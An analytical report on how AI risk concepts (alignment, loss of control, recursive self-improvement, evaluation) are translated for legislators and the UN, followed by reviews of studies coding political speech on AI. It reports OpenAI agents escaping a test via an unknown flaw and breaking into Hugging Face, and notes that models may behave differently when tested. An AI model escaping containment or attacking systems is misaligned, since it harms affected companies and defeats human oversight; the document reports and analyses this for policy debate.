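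Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know, and did not think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer flippant, which was a little unfair, since nobody can reliably calculate the figure and a confident number might have misled the council more. Coxon's estimate of "more likely than not" had no better basis, but it was an answer councillors could repeat.

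Dwyer then went beyond Menin's question and said that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that the models would stay under human control. Eight days later, Duff Gordon told MPs in London that OpenAI had found that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short and had decided not to release it. By then, the company had already trained the model. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because Dwyer was stating a principle and OpenAI may have believed before training that it could control the model. But a legislator with both transcripts could ask what case OpenAI had made before training began, a question that neither witness's prepared remarks would have suggested.

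Menin also asked why the public should accept Altman's remark, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Dwyer agreed that some risks were unacceptable, then returned to the benefits. OpenAI had reportedly fired researchers for sharing information about rogue agents, but Dwyer had not been involved in the decision and did not know the reason, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Companies had sent policy staff who could truthfully say they did not know. A subpoena can compel a company to appear, but it is less useful if the company doesn't send the person who knows the answer.

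The council was considering bills to require outside approval of AI systems that the city uses, to pay whistleblowers part of any fine, and to create a city-run kill switch. Duff Gordon's answer in London would be a problem for the kill switch, because a city is unlikely to be able to shut down OpenAI's models if OpenAI cannot always do so itself.

### The arguments over a ban

Supporters of a ban in these legislatures mainly argued that the limit has to come before the technology. In the Lords debate on an international moratorium in January, a speaker recalled Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days. The committee chose that limit long before anyone could keep an embryo alive that long, and it helped to set a standard abroad, as Parallel Parliament records. The comparison is a good reply to anyone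 who calls a ban on superintelligence premature. It also shows that Sobel's bill lacks a limit as easy to measure as 14 days, because no number marks the point at which a model becomes able to defeat a government.

Sanders argued that if experts say they cannot control a technology, companies should stop building it. Menin asked Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, about competition with China, the most common American objection to stopping. Turner replied that China was "not our only potential adversary", because companies were probably building another one at home, a misaligned AI that would be everyone's enemy. If he is right, winning the race would not protect the United States. But a senator who thinks misaligned AI is unlikely will still see an American ban mainly as helping China, so the argument about China depends on the technical question of how likely misalignment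 is.

British ministers opposed a national ban and emphasised how uncertain the arrival of superintelligence was, while the Cabinet Office said that no country could tackle the risks alone. Darren Jones, a former minister who took the warnings seriously, asked for a treaty on the regulated and safe development of superintelligence, "not a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour". Neither the government nor other opponents of a national ban claimed that superintelligence would be safe. A ban in Britain would do little about laboratories in California, so Sobel's supporters also asked for an international agreement. A country that has banned something at home may find it easier to ask others to do the same.

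The Business Committee also wants someone to have the power to forbid a dangerous system, so the disagreement is narrower than the word "ban" suggests. The proposals differ on when that power begins and who has to prove what. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a release, but this would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because they did so during a test. The committee's regulator could intervene during training and testing, but a company could carry on until the regulator found a reason to object. Sobel's bill would make it illegal to build the system, and would restrict what goes into it before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. The committee's approach gives up less of AI's possible benefits, provided that officials can find the danger in time. Until Parliament gives them a right to examine the models, they can look only at what the companies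 choose to show them.

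## How technical ideas were reworded for officials

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research paper about unintended harm from machine-learning systems. Its main example was a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up, and one hurrying across a room might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. Amodei and his colleagues thought they did not need to invoke extreme scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. Ten years later Amodei told the Security Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

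He had better reasons for alarm by then, so speaking to diplomats does not fully explain this. But the paper is a useful standard for judging the speeches. For each problem, it describes what goes wrong, explains why, and suggests experiments, and a speaker with a few minutes can rarely do all three.

### Alignment

To researchers, a cleaning robot that hides a mess to earn its reward is an example of an alignment failure. Ecuador's ambassador kept the high stakes but turned alignment into a problem of misuse when he explained it to the UN Security Council in 2023 as making sure that AI's discoveries serve us. According to the Council's record, he said that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had faced the same question. Those scientists worried about what governments would do with a bomb, and did not expect it to pursue a goal of its own.

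Sam Altman came closer to the researchers' meaning in 2026, when, Zee News reported, he described alignment to the Council as keeping AI systems under human control, making them reflect human values and having them help people guide what comes next. Control is part of the researchers' problem, but "human values" goes beyond the narrow sense of alignment, in which a model is aligned if it does what its developer wants, even if the developer wants to help a dictator.

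Altman also warned against anyone using AI to impose a worldview on everyone else, so he had clearly thought about disagreements over values. But he used one word for both the engineering task and the political dispute, which made the dispute sound like part of the engineering. Fifteen governments can all support "human values" while disagreeing about what those values are, and a laboratory cannot settle that disagreement for them.

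### Loss of control

Amodei published an essay about AI risk eleven days before he addressed the Council in September 2026. The essay and the address make a nearly ideal comparison because he discusses the same events in both, but he wrote the essay for general readers, not researchers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used the attack on Hugging Face to distinguish between the capabilities of OpenAI's agents and their misalignment, meaning how badly their behaviour departed from what people wanted. He then imagined agents that were equally misaligned but more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Readers can challenge several parts of this argument, for example by asking whether defenders would improve as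 quickly.

At the Council he said that AI could endanger humanity "if managed poorly", according to dpa-AFX. Neither dpa-AFX nor Zee News mentioned a botnet. The danger described was now to humanity rather than to the internet, and the steps that would lead to it were missing. Reporters may have cut some of those steps, and a short speech has less room for them than a 3,800-word essay. But most officials who were not in the chamber would have learned of the speech from reports like these, which included his conclusion but little of the argument for it.

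According to Zee News, Altman explained his own warning about losing "control of the future" by saying that AI could develop so quickly that people would no longer understand what was happening or be able to intervene. This explanation is easy to grasp and probably true, but it leaves out the tendency to work against human control, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a necessary part of the danger. A fast system that reliably did what people wanted would cause a different kind of trouble.

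The object of the phrase also changes. In a later essay Amodei wrote about losing control of "a model", a risk that depends on how carefully its developer trains it and whether anyone can look inside it. A company can lose control of a model and shut it down the next day, but losing control of the future implies that nobody gets another chance. A legislator who hears the same name for both could easily take the summer's incidents as proof of the claim about the future.

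### Recursive self-improvement

Amodei used "recursive self-improvement" in two ways within three months. In September he wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, meaning that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. In November he called for rules against "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explained. He said AI could not yet do this but might be able to in the near future.

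The word "full", which a politician can easily drop, makes the two statements consistent. An AI that writes code for researchers has automated one part of their work, but someone or something must still decide which experiments are worth running, interpret the results and choose what to train. Even if AI did all of this, a shortage of computing power for experiments might limit how much progress sped up.

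More than a thousand employees of AI companies acknowledged this in a July open letter, which Amodei signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) avoided the term, referring instead to "automating AI research", and said it was hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. By September Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build more AI. He may have seen internal evidence that justified this claim, but readers outside the company could not tell how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from more money and chips.

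Andy Burnham used the strict sense when he told MPs in November that AI building better models without people had come a lot closer. He kept the most important condition, that people are not involved, and gave no date. Mozambique's minister had made a less careful claim to the Security Council in 2023, that AI models were already programming themselves, so political wording does not always become less careful over time.

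### Evaluation

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing a model's tests and known risks. The card reported that outside researchers had found the model ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. It also warned that the tests were preliminary and used a version without special training for such tasks. Adding that training, or better tools, might change the result.

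Two months later, Altman proposed to senators that a model should have to pass a test of whether it could copy itself and escape. His proposal kept the basic idea but turned a preliminary finding about one version into a pass-or-fail test. Legislators need this kind of simplification because a law cannot set a standard as tentative as "ineffective, as far as we have tried", but they risk treating a pass as permanent.

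Jack Clark of Anthropic encouraged a similar confidence when he spoke to the Council that July. He noted that people are rigorously evaluated and tested on the job before they work in the emergency services or the military, and asked why AI should be different. This is a good argument for testing AI, but examiners have long experience of how people behave after passing such tests, and much less experience with new AI models. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter as Xerxes was more cautious, saying that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

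By September 2026, Amodei wanted evaluation to do more, telling the Council that it should let states assess the most advanced models and verify each other's commitments, according to Zee News. Inspectors would then have to know which models exist, and a government that wanted to cheat could hide its best one. Amodei's audience therefore needed to hear that finding a model may be even harder than testing it, the difficulty that Clark's audience needed to hear about in 2023.

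### The probability of catastrophe

The July letter began with the claim that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, called this a strange way to describe a disagreement over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He said that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately.

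He was right that the letter's wording would not make a reader think of extinction. His own figures also need care, because they are experts' beliefs rather than measurements. Bridge engineers can use records of past collapses, but AI experts must forecast an event without precedent.

Amodei (2026) objected to single figures for another reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected the image of AI as "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what people do and that the right choices could make it very small. A year earlier, at an Axios event, he had put the chance of things going really badly at 25%.

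The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted this without arguing for it. He called it an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which careful companies can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But a well-run company does not know how to align a superintelligence if nobody does.

Amodei is right that a probability means little to an official unless it comes with a policy. But this is a reason to give at least two estimates, one for carrying on as before and another for the rules he proposes. Daniel Kokotajlo did something like this when he gave separate probabilities for several courses of action and changed them after the July letter, stressing that they were guesses. Such estimates are as uncertain as any other forecast, but a legislator can at least see from them what the speaker thinks a law would achieve.

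### How doubt travels

When Burnham read to MPs from the AI Security Institute's letter in November, news reports differed on what the institute was unsure about. The Associated Press reported that the institute believes, "though is not certain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress and had warned of what could happen on the current trajectory.

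An institute that says it is "not certain" of something probably still believes it, while one that says it is "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress may think progress could turn out much slower or much faster than it expects. A sceptic could cite that uncertainty as a reason to wait, and a worried minister could cite it as a reason to prepare at once. Readers would have to check the letter itself to tell which version is closer.

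Burnham deserves some credit for including the doubt along with the warning, since MPs would have had no way of knowing if he had left it out. But his own phrase, "tipping point", which appeared in both reports and one headline, suggests a threshold with rapid change beyond it. Neither report attributes that idea to the institute, which described a gap that could open if present trends continued.

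Climate scientists have tried to deal with this problem by giving such words fixed meanings. In Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. A prime minister can read such a judgement aloud without changing its strength, if listeners know the scale.

### Engines, workers and geniuses

Clark told the Council that AI companies were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". Steam engines did come into use long before people understood them. Thomas Newcomen's was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how heat does work, and in the meantime boilers sometimes exploded. Testing can make a machine safer even before people understand how it works.

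Unlike an engine, whose builder decides the shape of every valve, an AI model gets the parts that generate its answers from training. An engine also runs the same way whether or not an inspector is present, while a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Clark was worried about subtle problems that nobody notices until people are using the system, whereas a burst boiler is an obvious failure.

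He introduced his other comparison by saying he wanted "to dramatize the issue". Briefers rarely say openly that they have chosen their words for effect. He asked members to think of AI as a type of human labour that anyone can buy, that works at computer speed, and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. This was a good way to explain why companies that sell AI could gain great political influence. It also led naturally to his request for testing, since employers want to know what a worker can do.

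The comparison with employees works less well for loss of control, because an employer can dismiss a disobedient worker and a court can punish one who breaks the law. Companies can also run thousands of copies of a model, which may all make the same mistake at once. Ambassadors who pictured ordinary employees would have been poorly prepared for what happened at Hugging Face.

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" makes the workforce much larger and gives it a different political meaning. Quartz counted the phrase twelve times in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The obvious question about AI as labour is who gets to buy it, but diplomats deal with countries every day and know that one may be hostile, so they will ask what its aims are and whether it is stronger than their own. The image could mislead them because a country has a government and usually some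 common purpose, and it takes evidence to show that a large number of AI agents would have either.

### Reactors, missiles and a wild horse

Guterres compared AI with nuclear technology when he spoke about institutions, and AI researchers also use the comparison to explain the technology itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, warned of a point at which AI's ability to build better AI becomes "like a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Amodei compared his proposed remedy to a control rod, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Under his proposal, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation.

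A chain reaction grows when each fission causes more than one other. AI self-improvement could speed up in a similar way if each generation of AI made it easier to build the next. But physicists can measure the reaction in a reactor, and nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. A control rod also works differently from a waiting period, because the rod absorbs neutrons so that each fission causes fewer others, while the waiting period delays the next generation of AI.

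The effect of the wait depends on how quickly AI would otherwise develop. If a company takes a year to build each generation, a 90-day wait after each one slows it by only about a fifth. If AI cut the building time to ten days, the same wait would allow fewer than four generations a year instead of 36. Amodei's rule would therefore slow development most in the runaway case he fears. But it wouldn't limit how much a company improves its AI in each generation, a weakness that isn't apparent from the control-rod image.

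He has also compared an international speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that he thought such a limit was right on the edge of what is possible. The comparison is encouraging because the two sides reached agreement despite distrusting each other, but they could count missile silos by satellite. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show whether a model inside is helping to design its successor.

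In 2023, China's ambassador talked about keeping AI from running away like a wild horse. This is a stock Chinese expression for something out of control, so it probably sounds more vivid in the English record than it did to him. A horse can be dangerous without meaning harm, which is an important point about AI. But unlike an AI agent, a horse gets tired, cannot copy itself, and does not hide what it is doing from its rider.

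Mozambique's comparison with the Sorcerer's Apprentice is closer to the technical problem. The apprentice tells a broom to fetch water, and it obeys until the house floods. When he chops it up, the pieces keep fetching. The broom does what he asked for instead of what he wanted, much like the cleaning robot in the 2016 example. But the story's ending gives false comfort, because the sorcerer comes home and stops everything.

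### "Pace the frontier"

In June 2026 Anthropic asked the major AI companies to consider a coordinated pause, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, people in the industry began to use a milder word, "pace". Altman said on a podcast that they might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

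In a letter published on 28 July, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow development but did not say whether anyone should use it. Some signatories had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan would be better than panicking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

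Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this caution made the letter possible, because it allowed people to sign even if they disliked the words "pause" and "slowdown", thought it was too early to act, or did not share a particular view of the risk. He endorsed the letter but would have preferred it to be more explicit about existential risk. If he is right, the wording was softened mainly for the colleagues whose signatures were needed, before any official read it. By one count he quoted, even this wording attracted only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

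OpenAI endorsed the letter the same day but put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". By contrast, within about a day news coverage had dropped the distinction that had won over cautious signatories. A CNN report on ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), stated on 29 July that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development.

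On 12 September Amodei used the phrase for a much stronger demand. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though this did not mean stopping training. He said he had opposed a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly act on their own, and trying to learn about alignment from them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His 2016 paper is some evidence against this, since he and his colleagues had found plenty to study in much weaker systems.

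The word "pace" had reassured employees of rival companies, but it did not reassure rival countries. Altman responded, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump, however, replied that "whoever wins AI wins", the blogger Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quoted the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The newspaper had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

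Altman took the idea to the Security Council on 23 September. He said companies were not locked into a race that made slowing down impossible.

By 30 November the phrase was part of a proposal for legislation, in which Amodei listed "pacing the frontier of AI" as one of five principles, separate from the waiting period that would limit self-improvement. Mynavi News described the principle as allowing the authorities to stop a company from training or deploying a model that had reached a certain level of capability without meeting the matching safety standards. Officials had gone from helping to develop tools to deciding whether a company could proceed. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, although a company whose model failed the standards would have to stop.

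Anthropic also announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The sceptical blog Tech Trenches pointed out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that investors had already read about a delay of more than a month, which Anthropic disclosed on 26 October among the business risks in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The essay presented the delay as an example for other companies and as support for a law. This is one of the clearest cases of the same speaker describing the same event differently to different readers, though both descriptions can be true, and a company has to warn investors about anything that might cost it money.

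### What briefers say about their listeners

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The comparison is affectionate, and it is fair because legislation is slow. But it also suggests that legislators would agree with Amodei if they moved faster, when some of them have understood his argument and disagree with it.

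Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, gave a more practical account in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. Most knew AI mainly from occasionally using tools such as ChatGPT, and very few were up to date on its risks. She recommended using familiar analogies.

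ControlAI, which later wrote Alex Sobel's bill, has an interest in showing that politicians respond well once someone explains the danger. The people who agreed to a meeting may also have been more curious than their colleagues. Her account is more reliable on what her listeners did not know, because an experienced briefer would notice such gaps quickly and have little to gain by inventing them. It is weaker evidence of what persuaded them, because they all met the same campaign group and nobody knows how they would have reacted to another explanation.

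Briefers compare AI to workers, engines and horses, perhaps partly because most listeners know AI only as a chatbot. A speaker cannot assume that a member of parliament knows what an AI agent is, let alone how training could give an agent an unintended goal. The briefer then has to choose whether to spend the meeting explaining the mechanism or the stakes.

### The dispute over frightening language

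Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council in September 2026 that the attack on his company had taught him how AI can stoke public fear, especially through "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery". Anthropomorphic language describes a machine as if it were a person. According to dpa-AFX, he said that fear-based narratives were not the way to make good decisions about such an important technology. Altman also said that some AI developers' statements sounded like the plots of bad science-fiction films, but he himself went on to warn about losing control of AI.

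Amodei's essay described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, a good example of what Delangue disliked. The description implies that the agents have beliefs and give up something they value, but neither is known to be true of AI agents. A politician who took it literally might look for a remedy in the agents' motives when the fault lay in how OpenAI had trained or contained them.

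Yet Amodei had himself complained about such language in January, when he criticised people who talked about AI risk in terms "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme measures without enough evidence. Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that words such as "quasi-religious" dismissed more worried people without answering them. Soares made a related complaint about the July letter, saying that "emerging risks" could mean either a model that breaks into another company or machines that replace humanity, and that readers would probably think only of the first.

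They would reply to Delangue that a warning can sound like science fiction and still be accurate. They are right, and politicians who reject a claim because it reminds them of a film have not examined it. Opponents of regulation use the same films. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, called Amodei's November plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The comparison is not evidence of whether a waiting period would work.

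Someone can share Delangue's objection to treating AI as a person without believing that AI is safe. Yi Zeng had made the same objection to the Council in 2023, calling it misleading, even irresponsible, for chatbots to say "I think" when there is no "I" in an AI model. He also warned of human extinction in that speech.

Even a plain description of the attack on Hugging Face is alarming. According to The Decoder, citing OpenAI's account, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a test, reached a machine with internet access and broke into the company. An official can ask how each step happened and who should have prevented it. Plain language is less effective for a warning about extinction, because there are no such steps to report yet. The speaker has to explain what steps they expect and why people would fail to stop them.

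## Studies of what politicians say about AI

A few well-chosen speeches can show how one executive or minister reworded an idea, but not how common the rewording is. To find that out, researchers collect many political texts and sort the passages into categories, a process called coding. The results depend on who did the coding, whether a second person would have agreed, and whether any category covers the idea in question. Most researchers who have studied AI in politics were interested in jobs, ethics or corporate influence, so their categories often omit loss of control over AI.

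### Six Senate hearings and the role of industry

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were among the 21 witnesses, who gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach listed each witness's affiliation, picked out statements of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. She argues that witnesses from industry put forward three ideas that senators then adopted.

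One idea was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but said current systems could not. Two months later Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. Leach found that senators often dropped such caveats.

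Another belief was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip-maker Nvidia, said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of the pause some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." A legislator who believes this has little reason to ask whether companies should be building AI at all.

Leach calls the remaining idea AI nationalism, the belief that American companies build American values into AI and must stay ahead of foreign rivals. To people who believe this, a proposal to restrain AI companies can seem to help China. Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned the senators against adopting China's state-driven approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened democracy.

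Leach concludes that these ideas led senators to treat AI's present harms, such as scams, discrimination and environmental damage, as worth accepting for benefits that nobody had yet demonstrated.

### Did the senators learn this from the companies?

Her quotations show that senators and company witnesses shared these ideas, but they are weaker evidence of who influenced whom. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, so he cannot have been repeating Dally's testimony, which came at the third. Coons also spoke about China at the first hearing, and Gupta did not testify until the fifth. Senators could still have picked up the ideas from companies elsewhere, and Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery did ask them at the first hearing to protect innovation.

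Leach does not report whether anyone else coded the transcripts or how often each idea came up. One careful reader can show that an idea was present and explain how it supports a policy, but to show that it dominated 15 hours of testimony, Leach would also have to count the statements that contradict it. She looked for understandings that relied on industry's view of the public interest or on older beliefs about technological progress, which made her less likely to notice others.

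Some of Leach's own material supports the opposite view. Blumenthal mentioned productive uses but added that "we haven't really talked about them much", which suggests that the discussion had mostly been about something else. None of the quotations she assigns to a particular hearing comes from the fourth, where most witnesses represented media businesses, or the sixth, where former employees of AI companies testified.

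It is also unclear who counts as industry. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but she lists 21 witnesses and places only eight purely in the technology industry. Adding Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she lists under both academia and industry, would make ten, but both are prominent critics of how companies develop AI. Her most extravagant example of a promised benefit, a value of at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic. He called this sum "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward" and, at the same hearing, asked for a compulsory kill switch. Someone who expects AI to be worth that much has more reason to fear that companies will rush.

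Company witnesses also asked for things that do not fit Leach's account. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power. Yet the two men supported licensing, and a regulator that can refuse a licence can do both. Montgomery, who testified alongside Altman, argued against regulating the technology itself, so the senators heard two quite different proposals from industry.

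When Jack Clark warned the Security Council about regulatory capture that July, he drew attention to his own company's advantage over governments, so his warning is even harder to explain as an attempt to keep them dependent on industry.

A supporter of Leach's argument could answer that companies often ask for rules in order to shape them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries frequently seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. A large AI company can afford a licence application and a team of testers more easily than a start-up can. Altman told senators that new laws should not stop smaller companies and open-source researchers, but a company would also say this if it only wanted to avoid suspicion.

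Motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to look at which companies support a particular rule. When British MPs questioned Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in October 2026, Anthropic welcomed a safety law more readily than the other two. If such laws mainly protected large companies, all three should have welcomed one equally. The difference is evidence against the simplest version of the capture argument, though Anthropic could still have wanted a law that would suit it.

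Industry may also have influenced Washington long before the hearings. Leach mentions the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In March 2020 it recommended that the government pay for a national AI research infrastructure. If such bodies had already persuaded Washington to think of AI as a strategic asset, the senators would have held that view before they heard it from Dally in 2023.

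Government documents from those years support part of this. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020. They often mentioned ethics among their general aims, but most of their proposals were for research funding, access to data, national security and a larger skilled workforce. Some treated public trust mainly as a way to get more people to use AI. Many called for public participation, but their concrete recommendations usually named experts from industry or government.

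Schiff suggests that government agencies tend to handle a new problem with the tools they already have, and that officials can turn privacy into policy more easily than inequality because engineers can offer technical fixes for privacy. Neither explanation requires companies to have written the agenda. His documents show that the economic view of AI was well established in Washington before ChatGPT, but they cannot show how that happened.

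### Who led the debate in Sweden

In Sweden, academics wrote more about AI in the newspapers than either companies or politicians did. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were about it. Three researchers, an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist, divided these up and recorded whether each piece's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Long-term risks meant hypothetical dangers and threats to humanity's existence.

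Academics wrote 31 of the opinion pieces, people in industry 15 and politicians 14. Eleven pieces were about long-term risk, and one professor, a mathematician, wrote four of them. Politicians wrote none of the eleven, and most of their pieces were not about risk at all. Computer scientists contributed more pieces than any other discipline, but none about long-term risk.

The numbers are small, and some totals in the published tables do not match the figures above them. Bruinsma and colleagues do not report how often two coders would have agreed on the same piece. One coder had co-written two of the pieces, so her colleagues coded those. They included one whose title said that scaremongering about AI hid the real problems. Editors decide what appears on an opinion page, and politicians can talk about AI in parliament instead. The study is therefore better evidence of who raised existential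 risk in Swedish newspapers before 2024 than of what Swedish politicians thought about it.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

The largest of these studies, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), examines how parties talk about AI's effects on work. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The researchers chose countries whose official records let them separate the speeches and identify each speaker, so the sample is not random. The countries include the United States, Britain, France, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya.

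The researchers first searched for words connected with AI, automation and algorithms in many languages, which produced 19,411 speeches. They kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since irrelevant ones could be discarded later. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then classified each speech by whether it connected the technology with work. For the 5,317 that did, the model recorded whether the speech described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted governments to do. The researchers withheld each speaker's party from the model so that it would not infer the speaker's views from it.

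To check the model, a person coded 538 speeches by hand. The person and the model agreed on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of cases. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, so Chueri and Törnberg also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.947. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. A second person then coded 190 speeches that the researchers had picked because they were difficult, and kappa fell to 0.679. The model is therefore reliable on ordinary speeches and less reliable on borderline ones, where human coders also tend to disagree.

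Proposals to support and invest in AI made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers called for. Regulation and restriction accounted for 21.8%, training for 20.6%, and compensation for workers who lose out for 2.3%. The calls for regulation were often about issues other than automation at work, and the largest group of them (36.1%) concerned copyright and the protection of creative workers and the media.

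Parties differed most in whether they described AI as a threat. Among speeches that took a clear view, about 90% of those by radical-left members described a threat to work, while roughly 80 to 86% of those by conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right mentioned opportunity. Social democrats mentioned both about equally. Members of governing parties were somewhat more positive than opposition members, even after controlling for ideology and country.

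This offers another explanation for the optimism that Leach found in the Senate. All the senators she quotes were Democrats, whose party held the presidency and the Senate majority at the time. Governing parties have to deliver economic growth and like to present a new technology as something they can manage. They may also meet more lobbyists, so industry influence could still contribute to the pattern. But lobbying alone would not easily explain why parties divide over AI along familiar lines.

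### Why the study cannot measure talk of loss of control

Chueri and Törnberg removed every speech that did not connect AI with work, which excluded almost three-quarters of the speeches from the original search. In the speeches that remained, job displacement and lost income made up 53.1% of what members said about AI as a threat. This figure does not show that politicians worry about jobs more than about losing control of AI. A member who warned that AI could wipe out humanity, but said nothing about employment, would not have been counted, and any warnings about biological weapons or runaway AI would mostly have been excluded too.

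The figure is also less certain than the study's main results. A program grouped short English summaries of the speeches by similarity, and the researchers then read samples and named the groups. The groups stayed much the same when they reran the program, but the researchers checked only the broader categories against human coding. One of the smaller groups, with 19.5% of the threat content, is about control in the workplace, where employers use AI to monitor and manage staff. This is a third meaning of "control", which diplomats use for human approval of attacks and scientists use for the ability to stop a system.

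Chueri and Törnberg used only debates in the main chamber of the lower house, or of the single house in countries that have only one. This excludes Lord Fairfax's warning in the House of Lords about extinction and everything that witnesses told committees. The data end in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

Their wider search does give a useful measure of how much parliaments talk about AI. The share of all speeches that matched it rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The search also caught speeches about other kinds of automation, so the true share was probably lower in both periods, but those extra matches don't explain the rise as easily. Over the same period, the proportion of matching speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%.

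To count warnings about loss of control, a researcher could read the same 19,411 speeches instead of searching them for the word "control", and code each one for misuse, loss of control and the remedy proposed.

### Whether Congress follows the public

People who explain AI risk to a wide audience often hope that public concern will reach legislators. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether public discussion of AI influenced members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. He collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. He used lists of keywords to identify three frames: innovation, meaning AI's value to the economy; competition, mainly with China; and ethics, which covered bias, privacy, safety and similar concerns.

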